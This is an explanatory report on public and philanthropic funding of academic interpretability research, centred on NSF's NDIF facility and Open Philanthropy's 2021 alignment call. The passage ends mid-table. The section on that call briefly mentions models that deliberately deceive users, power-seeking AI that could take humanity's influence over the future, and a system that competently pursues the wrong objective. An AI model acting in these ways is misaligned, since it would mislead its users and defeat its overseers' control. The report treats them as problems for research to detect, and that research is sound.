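# Public and philanthropic funding of academic interpretability research and its infrastructure

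## What academic interpretability research needs money for

Interpretability research studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Much of it happens inside AI companies, which own the largest models and the machines that run them. University groups study the same questions, and since 2023 they have received money and computing power from a small set of sources: the US National Science Foundation (NSF), philanthropies concerned with risks from advanced AI, AI companies, and a few governments. Several of these funders support the work because they expect it to make AI safer, which raises the question of how much their goals have influenced which academic projects got resources. Answering it requires knowing what the projects cost, which depends on the research method.

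### Activations, features and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. If a chatbot refuses some harmless requests, for example, a mechanistic explanation would name the components that trigger the refusals and show that the refusals stop when a researcher switches those components off. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical test for this kind of understanding. Someone who understands a network this way can predict what it will do, even on arbitrary inputs, or can use the knowledge in some other way, such as to control the network more precisely.

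Interpretability research relies on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while processing an input. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is an open-weight model, meaning outsiders can download its trained parameters and inspect its activations. It has 32 layers, each of which outputs 4,096 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text.

A single position in that list rarely stands for one thing; the same artificial neuron may respond to several unrelated topics. The leading hypothesis is that networks pack in more features than they have positions, which works as long as only a few features are active at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the packing. It is a small auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a sparse combination of many learned features, some of which humans can interpret. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024),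 in *Gemma Scope*, an SAE takes a list x of n activations and computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)  and then  x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

Here f(x) has far more than n entries, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimize ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀. The first term is the error in rebuilding x, and the second penalizes the number of non-zero entries. Each column of W_dec is then a candidate feature. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) gives a set of "pirate" features as an example. The model's default answer was that a language model has no feelings or preferences, but with those features active it answered as a pirate fond of plunder.

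A circuit is a set of connected components inside a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, describes a circuit that produces the answer "Austin". Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce that answer.

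### Why a chat window is not enough

A subscriber to a commercial chatbot can send text and read the replies, and an application programming interface (API) lets a program do the same in bulk. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this black-box access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. White-box access adds the model's weights, activations and gradients (how much the output would shift if an internal value changed slightly). The paper is about auditing, but the distinction also applies to interpretability, because studying circuits and features requires white-box access. Commercial APIs withhold activations and gradients, as Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) point out in *NNsight and NDIF*.

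Researchers also need to intervene on models, not just read their activations. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers moved from asking whether a network encodes some property, which is a question about correlation, to asking whether a component causes a behaviour, and then what algorithm the components carry out. The causal question requires an experiment. The procedure in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) is to propose internal variables, derive predictions from them, and intervene on the model to test those predictions.

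Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example. They feed Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and set three neurons in a middle layer to 10, which changes the model's continuation from "truth" to "lie". A researcher with only a text API could not find or set those neurons, even after collecting thousands of completions of that sentence.

Interpretability research has different costs from research on model outputs because it needs white-box access. Groups that study only outputs pay a modest fee per query, since the company spreads the cost of running the model over all its API customers. To study internals, a group needs an open-weight model and a machine large enough to hold it, or access to somebody else's. An ordinary grant cannot buy access to the internals of a closed commercial model, because the company does not sell it.

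### The bill for a university group

Academic interpretability research needs money first to pay the students and postdocs who choose the behaviour to explain, write the test inputs, form hypotheses and run the interventions. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* says that circuit discovery in particular "remains labor-intensive".

Academic laboratories need engineers as models grow. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, a laboratory with high-end graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run neural networks) can study models of up to about 70 billion parameters. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about one terabyte of GPU memory and would barely fit on thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs. Someone has to split a model that large across machines and make the experiment code work with the split, which most doctoral students in the field were not trained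 to do.

Researchers need GPU time to train interpretability tools and search for circuits, as well as to run the model. Sharkey and colleagues explain that SAE methods require a separate small network for every layer under study, and that each network typically has more parameters than the layer it interprets, though they add that nobody has established the full relative cost. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained more than 400 SAEs on the company's Gemma 2 models, using over a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Searching for circuits among the resulting features takes further GPU time. Many search methods test one intervention per candidate connection, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the main expense. Two layers with 32,768 features each have about a billion candidate connections between them.

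Storage can be a large expense because activations take up far more space than text. A token of text occupies a few bytes, but its activations at one point in Llama-3.1-8B occupy about 8,000, even at a reduced precision of two bytes per number. For the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store the activations from 8 billion tokens at a single site in one layer, and they saved about 20 pebibytes in all. Even so, they calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than computing them again. A group without enough storage has to recompute the activations for each run, which costs more. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a project led from Fudan University in Shanghai, generated activations during training, in a buffer that it periodically refilled and shuffled.

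Finally, research groups need money to maintain shared software. Most groups build their experiments on open-source libraries such as TransformerLens or NNsight, which give access to a model's internals in a few lines of code. NNsight wraps all 217 basic operations of PyTorch, the standard programming framework for neural networks. Each time PyTorch changes or a new model has an unusual design, someone has to check that the library still works.

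An ordinary research grant handles the first of these costs well. It typically supports a professor and one or two junior researchers for a few years to answer a stated question, and stipends are easy to predict. Nothing forbids the professor to budget for the rest, but the fit is poor:

- An engineer who can run a model across several machines has offers from companies and wants a post that outlasts a three-year award. A single group may need that person for only part of the year.
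- Demand for GPUs and disks comes in bursts. A cluster that is right for an average week is too small for the one large run, and a cluster that is right for the large run stands idle afterwards and is out of date within a few years.
- Software upkeep yields no new finding for reviewers to reward, benefits mostly outsiders, and matters most after the grant has ended.

These are inferences from how project grants work, and there is less direct evidence. The closest thing to a measurement is a survey of 184 interpretability papers by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. Of the papers that had appeared since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, although open-weight models with much higher scores were already available. They suspect that engineering and infrastructure barriers are the reason. That is plausible, but some researchers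 prefer small models because they are easier to analyze, and a count of papers cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Paying to train SAEs at scale is also risky because a proposal fixes its methods years before the last of the money is paid out, and the standing of SAEs has shifted within that span. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls sparse dictionaries, which include SAEs, a dominant approach but notes that supervised methods often outperform them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a Google DeepMind update that reported negative results for SAEs and gave them lower priority, yet in December of that year the company released a larger set of SAEs than before.

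### Who pays

The NSF is the US government's main agency for basic research outside medicine. Its largest award for interpretability research is $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that hosts large open-weight models so that researchers can run experiments on their internals remotely. When it announced the award, NSF said academia lacked the ability to view such models' internal computations.

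Most of the philanthropic money comes from safety funders, meaning those who say they fund AI research to reduce severe risks from advanced AI. Arb Research's review, which received funding from the largest of them, uses "AI safety" for technical work intended to keep future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world.

That largest safety funder is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). The new name reflects an effort to direct other donors' money as well as that of Good Ventures. Its mission across global health, animal welfare and AI is still to help others as much as it can with the resources it has. Coefficient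 Giving (2025) argues that competition leaves AI safety underfunded because frontier companies collect the rewards of more capable systems quickly, while the risks fall largely on others. Its spending on technical AI safety, which includes interpretability, reached $157 million in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Grants made before the name change appear below under the old name.

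Schmidt Sciences, the research philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, aims to speed up scientific discovery with advanced tools. It also commissioned the review by Sharkey and colleagues. Two much smaller funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund, matter for software and early-career researchers. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants to improve humanity's long-run prospects, mainly by reducing catastrophic risks. Manifund is a charity that runs an online platform where donors and appointed grantmakers fund projects, many in AI safety.

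OpenAI says it exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Anthropic says it develops advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind says its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, and it contributes mainly through free tools. The UK government's AI Security Institute works to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks from advanced AI, and it funds outside research for that purpose.

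### The forms that support takes

The same amount of funding can be more useful to a group in one form than in another. The terms below are typical, but individual awards vary.

| Form | Who controls the use | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Project grant | The lead researcher, within the proposal's aims and budget; major changes need the funder's consent | A fixed term, commonly one to five years |
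| Cooperative agreement | The university, with the government agency taking a substantial part in the work | A fixed term, often five years, with reviews on the way |
| Gift | The laboratory, within any broad purpose the donor has named | Often until the money runs out |
| Regranting | An intermediary picks the recipient, who then spends on the intermediary's terms | Often a year or less |
| Compute credits | The researcher picks the experiment; the provider decides which models or machines are on offer | Until the credits run out or expire |
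| Free tools | Any user, within the licence; the maker decides which models the tools cover | Indefinitely for a downloaded copy; updates are at the maker's discretion |

Gifts suit the costs that fit worst in a project budget, because nobody has to forecast each one. They are also the easiest form of funding for a donor to stop. In regranting, a funder gives a budget to an intermediary or an individual, who chooses the final recipients. This can get a few thousand dollars to a student or a programmer faster than a large foundation could, but the original funder gives up its say over who receives the money.

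Compute credits are prepaid use of a company's models or cloud machines, so they can't cover an engineer's salary. Credits for cloud machines buy GPU time, which researchers can use to run an open-weight model and intervene on its internals freely. Credits for a closed model's API buy more black-box access, which researchers can use to label features or write experiment code, but not to study the closed model's internals.

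When a company releases a free tool, it has already paid to develop it. Lieberum and colleagues released their SAEs under a licence that permits almost any use with attribution, and said research outside industry needed them because training a full set is expensive. Zhengfu He and colleagues published 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B so that other groups would not have to repeat the training. Such releases can influence what people study without any call for proposals. A doctoral student who has ready-made SAEs for Gemma but none for a rival model has a good reason to work on Gemma.

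One project often draws on several of these forms of funding at once. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge the NSF award for funding the NDIF service and the NNsight library. Open Philanthropy supported six of the paper's authors, including the group's leader, David Bau of Northeastern University. Manifund's regranting programme supported a seventh, and a postdoctoral fellowship supported an eighth. The main computing power came from DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

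## The National Science Foundation's award for NDIF, and how the facility works

Ordinary project grants are poorly suited to paying for engineers, large machines and software upkeep, and NSF is trying to pay for all three through NDIF. It announced $9 million for Northeastern University in Boston to build the facility. David Bau, a computer scientist there, is the principal investigator. Open Philanthropy has supported research in Bau's laboratory, but the facility depends mainly on public money.

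### The terms of the award

NSF made the award in May 2024 as cooperative agreement 2408455, which runs until 30 April 2028. NSF commits the announced $9 million in instalments. *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, an entry in the commercial database HigherGov, lists the amounts NSF has obligated, or legally committed. The first was $1,609,400, and the total had reached $6,191,643 by 12 August 2025. By then, about a third of the way through the four years, NSF had committed 69% of the announced sum, leaving $2.8 million.

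The funding came through NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which pays for shared computing systems and research software. NSF therefore treated NDIF as a piece of national equipment, and Northeastern had to promise a working service instead of findings about a particular model. The award's abstract commits the university to three parts:

- A computing service that keeps the largest open-weight models on GPUs, where scientists anywhere in the country can run experiments on them remotely.
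- An open-source software library, NNsight, in which researchers write their experiments. The same code has to work on the shared service and on a scientist's own smaller machine.
- A national training programme with online modules, course materials and in-person workshops. Northeastern develops it with the Public Interest Technology University Network, a consortium of 63 universities and colleges.

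The training programme is meant to spread expertise beyond the few universities that already have an interpretability group. According to Northeastern University's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI*, students who attend a workshop should then help colleagues at their own institutions. The university planned to hold the workshops on its campuses around the United States.

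Northeastern does not own the main hardware. The plan was to run NDIF on DeltaAI, a GPU cluster that NSF funds separately at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. DeltaAI had not yet opened when NSF announced the award. NCSA expected the cluster to triple the centre's computing capacity for AI, according to its *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Northeastern planned no subawards, according to the award record, so none of the $9 million was due to go to Illinois that way. Most of the money therefore probably pays for software and people, and NSF's full spending on NDIF probably exceeds the announced figure by the cost of the machine time.

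NDIF's staff list includes a principal software engineer, two research software engineers and a technical outreach manager, alongside Bau and four other Northeastern professors.

### Where safety stood among the reasons

NSF gave many reasons for the award in its announcement, and safety was one of the later ones. The first was that academics lacked the computing resources to look inside models, which often have more than 100 billion parameters. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, hoped for new insights into how the models work and "greater awareness of their potential impacts on society". Dilma DaSilva, then acting head of the agency's computing directorate, spoke of transparency, accountability and responsible development. NSF also promised benefits for medicine, neuroscience, linguistics and the humanities, and a better-trained workforce.

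Eleni Miltsakaki, the NSF programme director for NDIF, made the clearest statement about safety. She said the facility would help researchers "explore the factors that ensure LLMs are safe and secure", and linked this to the White House executive order on AI then in force. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the agreement with Northeastern continued, which suggests that it did not depend on the order.

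The award's abstract lists safety as one of several topics. NDIF is meant to advance understanding of AI systems' capabilities, "as well as their limitations, robustness, safety issues, and impacts on human society". Bau followed a similar order in Northeastern University's news story, *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, asking about capabilities, limitations and biases before potential safety issues. He presented the main question as a scientific one, the basis of what he called "synthetic cognition". His colleague Byron Wallace raised the example of hospitals, which need to know what information a model has used before they rely on it for patient care.

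Public announcements are written for several audiences, so the order in which they list reasons is weak evidence of what persuaded NSF's reviewers. The rules for using the facility are better evidence. NDIF's *The Fabric* opens the NSF-funded machines to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, and it doesn't restrict the topic. A linguist studying how a model represents grammar can use the same service as someone studying deception.

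The advisory board is similarly broad. All eleven members listed for 2025 work at universities or university supercomputing centres, and none represents an AI company or a safety funder. NSF's funding has made safety research easier, but NDIF does not steer users towards that research.

### One experiment, from laptop to cluster and back

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues illustrate the software with activation patching, a standard interpretability experiment. The researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the copied activations carried information that matters for the answer.

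The example uses two prompts, "The Louvre is located in the city of" and "The Colosseum is located in the city of". Llama-3.1-8B normally completes the first with "Paris". The experiment replaces the sixth layer's output activations at the last token of "Louvre" with those from the last token of "Colosseum". The model then completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome". At that depth, the activations at the landmark's name evidently carry enough information to determine the city.

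In the version of the system that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, a remote experiment of this kind goes through six steps.

1. The researcher installs NNsight on a laptop and names the model. NNsight fetches only an outline of it, with the shape of each layer and none of the weights, so the laptop needs no GPU.
2. The researcher writes the edit in ordinary Python inside a marked block. One line copies the activations and another asks to save the model's output. Setting an option called "remote" to true sends the work to NDIF; without it, the same code runs locally.
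3. NNsight records these operations without carrying them out. When the block ends, it has a complete description of the experiment, which the paper calls an intervention graph.
4. NNsight converts the graph to a text format and sends it to NDIF. The server places it in a queue for the copy of Llama that is already in GPU memory.
5. The model processes both prompts. When it reaches the sixth layer, the server carries out the user's edit, and the remaining layers continue from the altered activations.
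6. NDIF returns the values that the researcher asked to save. It deletes other intermediate values as soon as no remaining operation needs them.

The fifth step is more complicated for very large models. NDIF splits such a model's weights into pieces, called shards, across several GPUs, and the server sends the full experiment to every shard. When the edit needs activations spread over several GPUs, NDIF gathers them, applies the edit to the complete set and splits the result again. The researcher writes the same line of code whether or not the model is split.

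The graph has a precise definition. Write the model's own computation as C = (V, A, E), where V contains the values, A contains the operations, and E contains the arrows between them. The user's edit is another graph, C′ = (V′, A′, E′). Two sets of arrows connect the graphs:

getters G ⊆ V × A′  and  setters S ⊆ V′ × A.

A getter passes a value from the model to one of the user's operations, and a setter passes the result back to one of the model's operations. In the Louvre experiment, a getter reads the output of the sixth layer, and a setter passes the altered output to the seventh.

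The combined graph must not contain a loop, so a user can't take a value from the twentieth layer and write it into the sixth during the same pass, because the sixth layer has already finished. That experiment needs two passes, with the value carried from the first to the second. NNsight lets users bundle several passes into one request, called a session, so such values can stay on the server. Sessions also let users train small add-on networks remotely, which takes many passes in a row.

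NNsight has changed since the paper. Earlier versions recorded operations through stand-in objects, but version 0.5, which NDIF announced in June 2025, let users run any code inside the marked block. According to the project's current documentation, the library extracts the code in the block, compiles it, and runs it in a separate thread alongside the model. Version 0.5.16 (2026) sends the user's source code to the server, partly so that the laptop and the server can use different versions of Python. Experiments look much the same to the researcher, but the change affects how NDIF has to protect its users from each other.

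### Keeping users' experiments apart

If users share one copy of a model and one of them changes the sixth layer, the next might unknowingly study a damaged model. To prevent this, NDIF's original design applies each edit only while its own request runs, and NNsight removes its attachments to the model afterwards. Users also work with a copy of the parameters and cannot reach the originals.

Each loaded model also runs only one request at a time, so the many users who share it take turns. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this sequential co-tenancy. They planned a parallel version in which the server would combine several users' prompts into one batch and confine each person's edits to their own rows of the batch. That would serve more people per GPU, but experiments would be harder to keep apart because they would run at the same time.

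Some companies require researchers to accept a licence before downloading a model from Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open-weight models. NNsight has to fetch its outline of the model from Hugging Face, so a researcher without permission to access the model there can't use it through NDIF either.

Earlier systems handled sharing differently. An ordinary supercomputer gives each researcher exclusive use of some machines, and the researcher has to load the model onto them. Petals, a volunteer network, spreads a model's layers over many people's computers and leaves the experiment code on the researcher's own machine. Garçon, an internal system at Anthropic, lets researchers run arbitrary code on a hosted model. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, this makes it unsafe for several people to share one copy of the model, so each user needs a separate one.

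The same objection now applies to NDIF. The paper's argument that sharing was safe relied on the intervention graph, which limited requests to operations that NNsight had recorded. A server that accepts source code needs another safeguard, such as an isolated environment that permits only certain functions. The 2024 paper describes the older design, so it doesn't show how well the current service is safeguarded.

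NDIF does not provide access to closed models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that a company could offer the same kind of access to its own models without giving away the weights, and they encourage commercial providers to try it. A later paper from Bau's laboratory, *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, also presents NNsight as a way to probe and customize a model "without taking custody of the weights". The obstacle is getting companies to agree, and NSF's award gives them no particular reason to do so.

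### How fast the service is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested whether remote experiments are fast enough to be useful. In their main comparison, they ran activation patching on their own high-end GPU machine and then through NDIF. Each run used 32 sentences from a standard test in which a model must work out which of two named people receives something. For models of different sizes, they measured the time to get the model ready and the time to run the patching. OPT in the table below is a family of open-weight models from Meta.

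| Model | Set-up, own machine | Set-up, NDIF | One patching run, own machine | One patching run, NDIF | Runs before own machine is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.64 s | 0.15 s | 0.02 s | 0.54 s | 1 |
| OPT, 6.7 billion | 3.47 s | 0.32 s | 0.26 s | 0.55 s | 11 |
| OPT, 66 billion | 23.70 s | 0.42 s | 1.89 s | 2.74 s | 28 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43.62 s | 0.70 s | 1.99 s | 2.37 s | 114 |

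The last column is arithmetic on the published averages. It is only approximate, because the remote times varied from run to run.

NDIF saves set-up time because its models are already loaded. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took almost 24 seconds to load a 66-billion-parameter model on their own machine, but less than half a second to connect to the hosted copy. Patching was slower through NDIF at every model size because requests and results have to cross the network. They report that remote execution becomes faster for models with about three billion parameters or more, but this holds only if loading time is counted.

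Which figure matters depends on how people work. A student who wants to test a single idea benefits from the quick start. A group that already has suitable GPUs and plans thousands of runs will finish sooner on its own machines. A group without such GPUs could not have loaded the 70-billion-parameter model at all, so the comparison hardly matters to it.

A second test compared private copies of NDIF and Petals, run on the same server over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two performed similarly when they simply passed text through a model, but NDIF was much faster for patching. Petals has to send activations to the user's computer for editing and then receive them back, whereas NDIF edits them on the server and can return just the final measurement.

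The NNsight paper also compares the library with three other interpretability libraries, all running locally on models of up to 8.5 billion parameters. Patching times were close for the larger models, and the main difference was that TransformerLens took about three times as long to load a model. Researchers with small models and a local GPU therefore have little reason to choose NNsight for speed. Its advantage for them is that the same code can later run on models too large for that GPU.

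The test most relevant to a national facility simulated up to 100 simultaneous users. Each simulated user sent a prompt of up to 24 tokens to Llama-3.1-8B, which ran on a single 48-gigabyte GPU, and requested the activations from a randomly chosen layer. As the number of users grew, the median waiting time rose roughly in proportion and waiting times became less predictable, as one would expect from a queue.

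The test used very light requests and a small model. A user who trains a small network inside a session could occupy a model for far longer than someone who reads one layer, and everyone behind them would wait. The test shows that the service can handle many short requests at once without failing, but it gives little idea of how long users would wait for a 405-billion-parameter model in the week before a conference deadline.

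### What sharing saves

Very large models show the financial case for NDIF most clearly. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. Ten GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each can't hold them, even before the model processes any text. Rented machines commonly have eight GPUs, so a group would need to rent two machines, with sixteen GPUs in total.

Renting sixteen GPUs for a year amounts to 140,160 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary widely, but at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $420,000. If 50 groups shared the machines equally, each would pay about $8,400 and get 175 hours a year on all sixteen GPUs. That is enough time for many experiments, since a typical one lasts seconds. A group that rented the machines alone would leave them idle for most of the year.

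That calculation excludes staff costs. NSF's award averages $2.25 million a year. Adding all of it to the rental bill raises the annual total to about $2.67 million, or $53,000 for each of the 50 groups, still far below the $21 million that 50 separate year-round rentals would cost. On these assumptions, sharing is cheaper than renting separately once seven groups take part.

However, few groups would rent such machines all year. Renting sixteen GPUs for two weeks at the same price would cost about $16,000, much less than $53,000. The shared service would need about 166 groups to break even with short rentals like this.

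Requiring 166 groups is probably too demanding a test. Part of the award pays for software and teaching that also help people who never use the hosted models, and a group that rents machines still has to find someone who can split the model across them. But the range from seven groups to 166 shows that the case for NDIF depends heavily on how many people use it and on whether they would otherwise have rented a machine for a year, for two weeks or not at all.

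### The facility in 2026

In December 2024, NDIF invited researchers to test a pilot version of its largest hosted model, Llama 3.1 405B, in exchange for free access. NDIF has since moved from a pilot to general availability, and researchers can now register for a free key and start from an online notebook, according to NDIF's *Get Started*. In October 2025, NDIF opened a public test of Workbench, a website where people can run experiments on hosted models without writing code. NNsight is available worldwide, including to people who do not qualify to use the American machines.

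NDIF's hardware is modest for a national facility. Its home page as of June 2026, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40 GPUs each, or 32 GPUs in all. The machines are part of Delta, a companion cluster to DeltaAI at NCSA. The eight H200s have 141 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,128 gigabytes in total, which is enough to hold Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per parameter with some room left for activations.

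It does not leave room for another model of similar size. The home page marks the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and marks Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 as "warm". This presumably means the smaller models stay loaded and the service loads the larger ones on request. If so, the nearly instant start in the paper's tests applies to the hot models, and users of the largest models have to wait for them to load.

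The models are also ageing. Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also offers OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J and an image generator, and says that users can deploy further models on demand, so the featured list understates what researchers can study. Still, NDIF aims to close the gap between the models academics examine and the strongest ones available, and that gap returns with each new generation of open-weight models.

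NDIF reports more than 110 published papers from researchers who used NDIF or NNsight, over 1,200 members in its online discussion group, and a reach of more than 100 universities and laboratories. These figures show that the software has a substantial community, but they do not measure how many people use the hosted models, since anyone can run NNsight on their own machine without sending a request to Illinois.

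The paper count has the same weakness. According to NDIF's *National Deep Inference Fabric*, the team has built an automated tool that finds papers "citing or using" the service or the library, but a paper can cite either without using it. The team also asks researchers to email when they publish, to help track the project's impact. Counts of active accounts, completed requests and GPU-hours by institution would be much better measures of what NSF has bought. The home page's headline counters instead cover papers, software repositories, GitHub stars and GPUs.

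In research that NDIF has publicized, Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, working with Bau's laboratory, found components of language models that copy whole concepts, including words that span several tokens. These are separate from induction heads, which earlier researchers had identified and which help a model continue a pattern by copying a token it has already seen. The finding is basic research into how language models work, with no immediate safety application. It came from the laboratory that builds the tools, so it is weak evidence of NDIF's value to outsiders.

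NDIF relies on a supercomputing centre, so the centre's interruptions can stop experiments across the country, unlike the failure of a single university laboratory's server. Gregory Bauer of NCSA announced that all Delta and DeltaAI services would stop for twelve hours on 18 June 2025 for network work. A notice of 20 March 2026 in ACCESS's *System and Infrastructure Status News*, which covers NSF-supported computing centres, reports that a hardware fault during a software update had made a main file system on both clusters unavailable and that new jobs could not start. These records concern the host clusters, and models that NDIF had already loaded may have kept running during the second incident.

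Cuts at NSF are a more serious risk. HigherGov lists another cooperative agreement between NSF and Northeastern, number 2119930, that lost its last fifteen months when its end date moved from July 2026 to 2 May 2025. It appears on the list of awards that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had fully or partly terminated. The agreement ended early even though NSF had obligated $8.95 million to it. As of August 2025, the NDIF record still listed that award as ongoing, with its original end date. The $2.8 million that NSF had yet to commit to NDIF was the part most exposed to a smaller budget.

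NDIF has some support beyond the award. Its home page lists Northeastern, NCSA, the university network and the national pilot for AI computing, NAIRR, among its supporters. The award's abstract mentions no funding after April 2028. The code for both NNsight and the NDIF server would remain available without NSF funding because it is open source, and another university could run its own service on its own GPUs. The hosted models would disappear unless someone continued to provide the machines. NSF's commitment to the four staff engineers is longer and larger than most project grants could offer, but their salaries would need a new source when it ends.

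## Open Philanthropy's grants to university interpretability groups

In 2021, Open Philanthropy published a request for proposals that explained what it wanted from interpretability research and why. It made the first grants to David Bau and other professors in April 2022, and had supported Bau's laboratory for two years when NSF made the NDIF award in May 2024.

### What the 2021 call asked for

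Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* sought research on alignment, which it described as the problem of creating AI systems more capable than their designers that still robustly try to do what the designers intended. Anyone, including company employees and independent researchers, could apply for up to $1 million over up to two years. Interpretability was one of four research directions, alongside measuring risks, improving human feedback in training, and making models truthful.

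Proposals were two to five pages long. Applicants had to describe their planned steps, the result they hoped for, and how that result would reduce the risks that worried Open Philanthropy. They could meet the last requirement by explaining how the work would make power-seeking AI systems less likely to cause humanity to lose most or all of its influence over the future. Open Philanthropy advised applicants to spend most of the proposal on the research itself, but said it would examine the argument about risk critically. Grantees had to send it a three-page progress report every six months and a final report.

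Safety therefore counted for more here than in the NDIF award, which did not require researchers to connect their work to it.

The call linked interpretability most closely to a failure it called competent misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar setting but pursues the wrong objective. For example, a robot trained to find the exit in buildings where it is always a green door may skilfully find its way to a green cupboard in a new building instead. Tests in the original buildings would not reveal the mistake, but a researcher who could see what the robot was looking for might predict it.

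Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the call for proposals, and their *Interpretability* (2021) contains the detailed guidance for applicants. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that guidance, so an industry researcher helped decide which academic projects would be eligible.

Olah argued that developers can test only for problems they anticipate. Programmers catch many hidden faults in ordinary software by reading the code. Olah compared a network's parameters to the assembly instructions of a complex program. If researchers could translate the parameters into algorithms people understand, auditors could review a model much as programmers review code.

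His evidence that this could work included an analysis of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Researchers had found neurons for religion, mental health, pregnancy and other personal characteristics, and one LGBT-related neuron made the phrase "I feel accepted" more likely. Most bias research focused on a few categories such as race and gender, so they had found concerns that few people were checking for.

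Olah set several requirements for projects:

- They should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
- Their methods should work on standard, widely used networks and be able to discover unexpected algorithms, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
- A rigorous account of a narrow part of a model was preferable to a looser account of the whole.
- The methods should have a plausible path to a full understanding of a network, and the effort should not grow exponentially with the size of the model.

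These requirements ruled out much interpretability research. For example, training a classifier to check whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs would not qualify, because it assumes in advance what to look for and does not recover an algorithm from the parameters.

However, safety goals influenced the methods more than the subjects in this call, and none of the requirements restricted the topic to safety. Olah named some questions of special interest, such as whether a model deliberately deceives its users and how it represents their beliefs and emotions, but he also welcomed work that made general progress on understanding networks. A group could propose to study how a model handles grammar, as long as the method was suitable, and argue that it would later help auditors.

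### Small circuits or large models

In the call, Open Philanthropy expressed particular interest in applying mechanistic interpretability to larger models. According to Olah, the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered, a curve detector in an image network, had about 50,000 parameters. A language model with 70 billion parameters has about 1.4 million times as many.

Olah hoped that regularities inside networks would narrow the gap. In the early layers of image networks, many neurons detect the same feature at different angles or sizes, and recognizing this can simplify the analysis by a factor of up to 50. A similar reduction on a 70-billion-parameter model would still leave the equivalent of 28,000 such circuits to explain.

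Neurons with several unrelated meanings were another obstacle. Olah imagined an auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, which looks like bias. The connection between the "female" and "nurse" neurons is much harder to interpret if the former also responds to wheels and trees, and the latter to cars and waterfalls. Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" a network into one whose neurons each have one meaning. Researchers later attempted this for language models using sparse autoencoders.

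Alignment researcher Paul Christiano had a different priority, commenting on Olah's text that he was very excited about this kind of research, especially work on small parts of models without too much concern for scale. He thought it could provide compelling warnings about future risks. The disagreement matters for universities because a doctoral student can study a small circuit on one or two GPUs, while research on very large models needs the shared machines and engineers that NSF later funded through NDIF.

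### The awards of April 2022

The awards that followed total $16,604,737 across all research directions, according to the latest figure in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. The six interpretability recipients are Bau at Northeastern, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia University in Montreal, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Surya Ganguli at Stanford, Roger Grosse at the University of Toronto, and Yonatan Belinkov at the Technion in Israel.

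The total has changed at least twice, so older figures are still in circulation. A 2022 version, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects*, gives $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy later raised the figure to $15,700,072, and the list of recipients also changed.

| Version | Total for all directions | Interpretability recipients |
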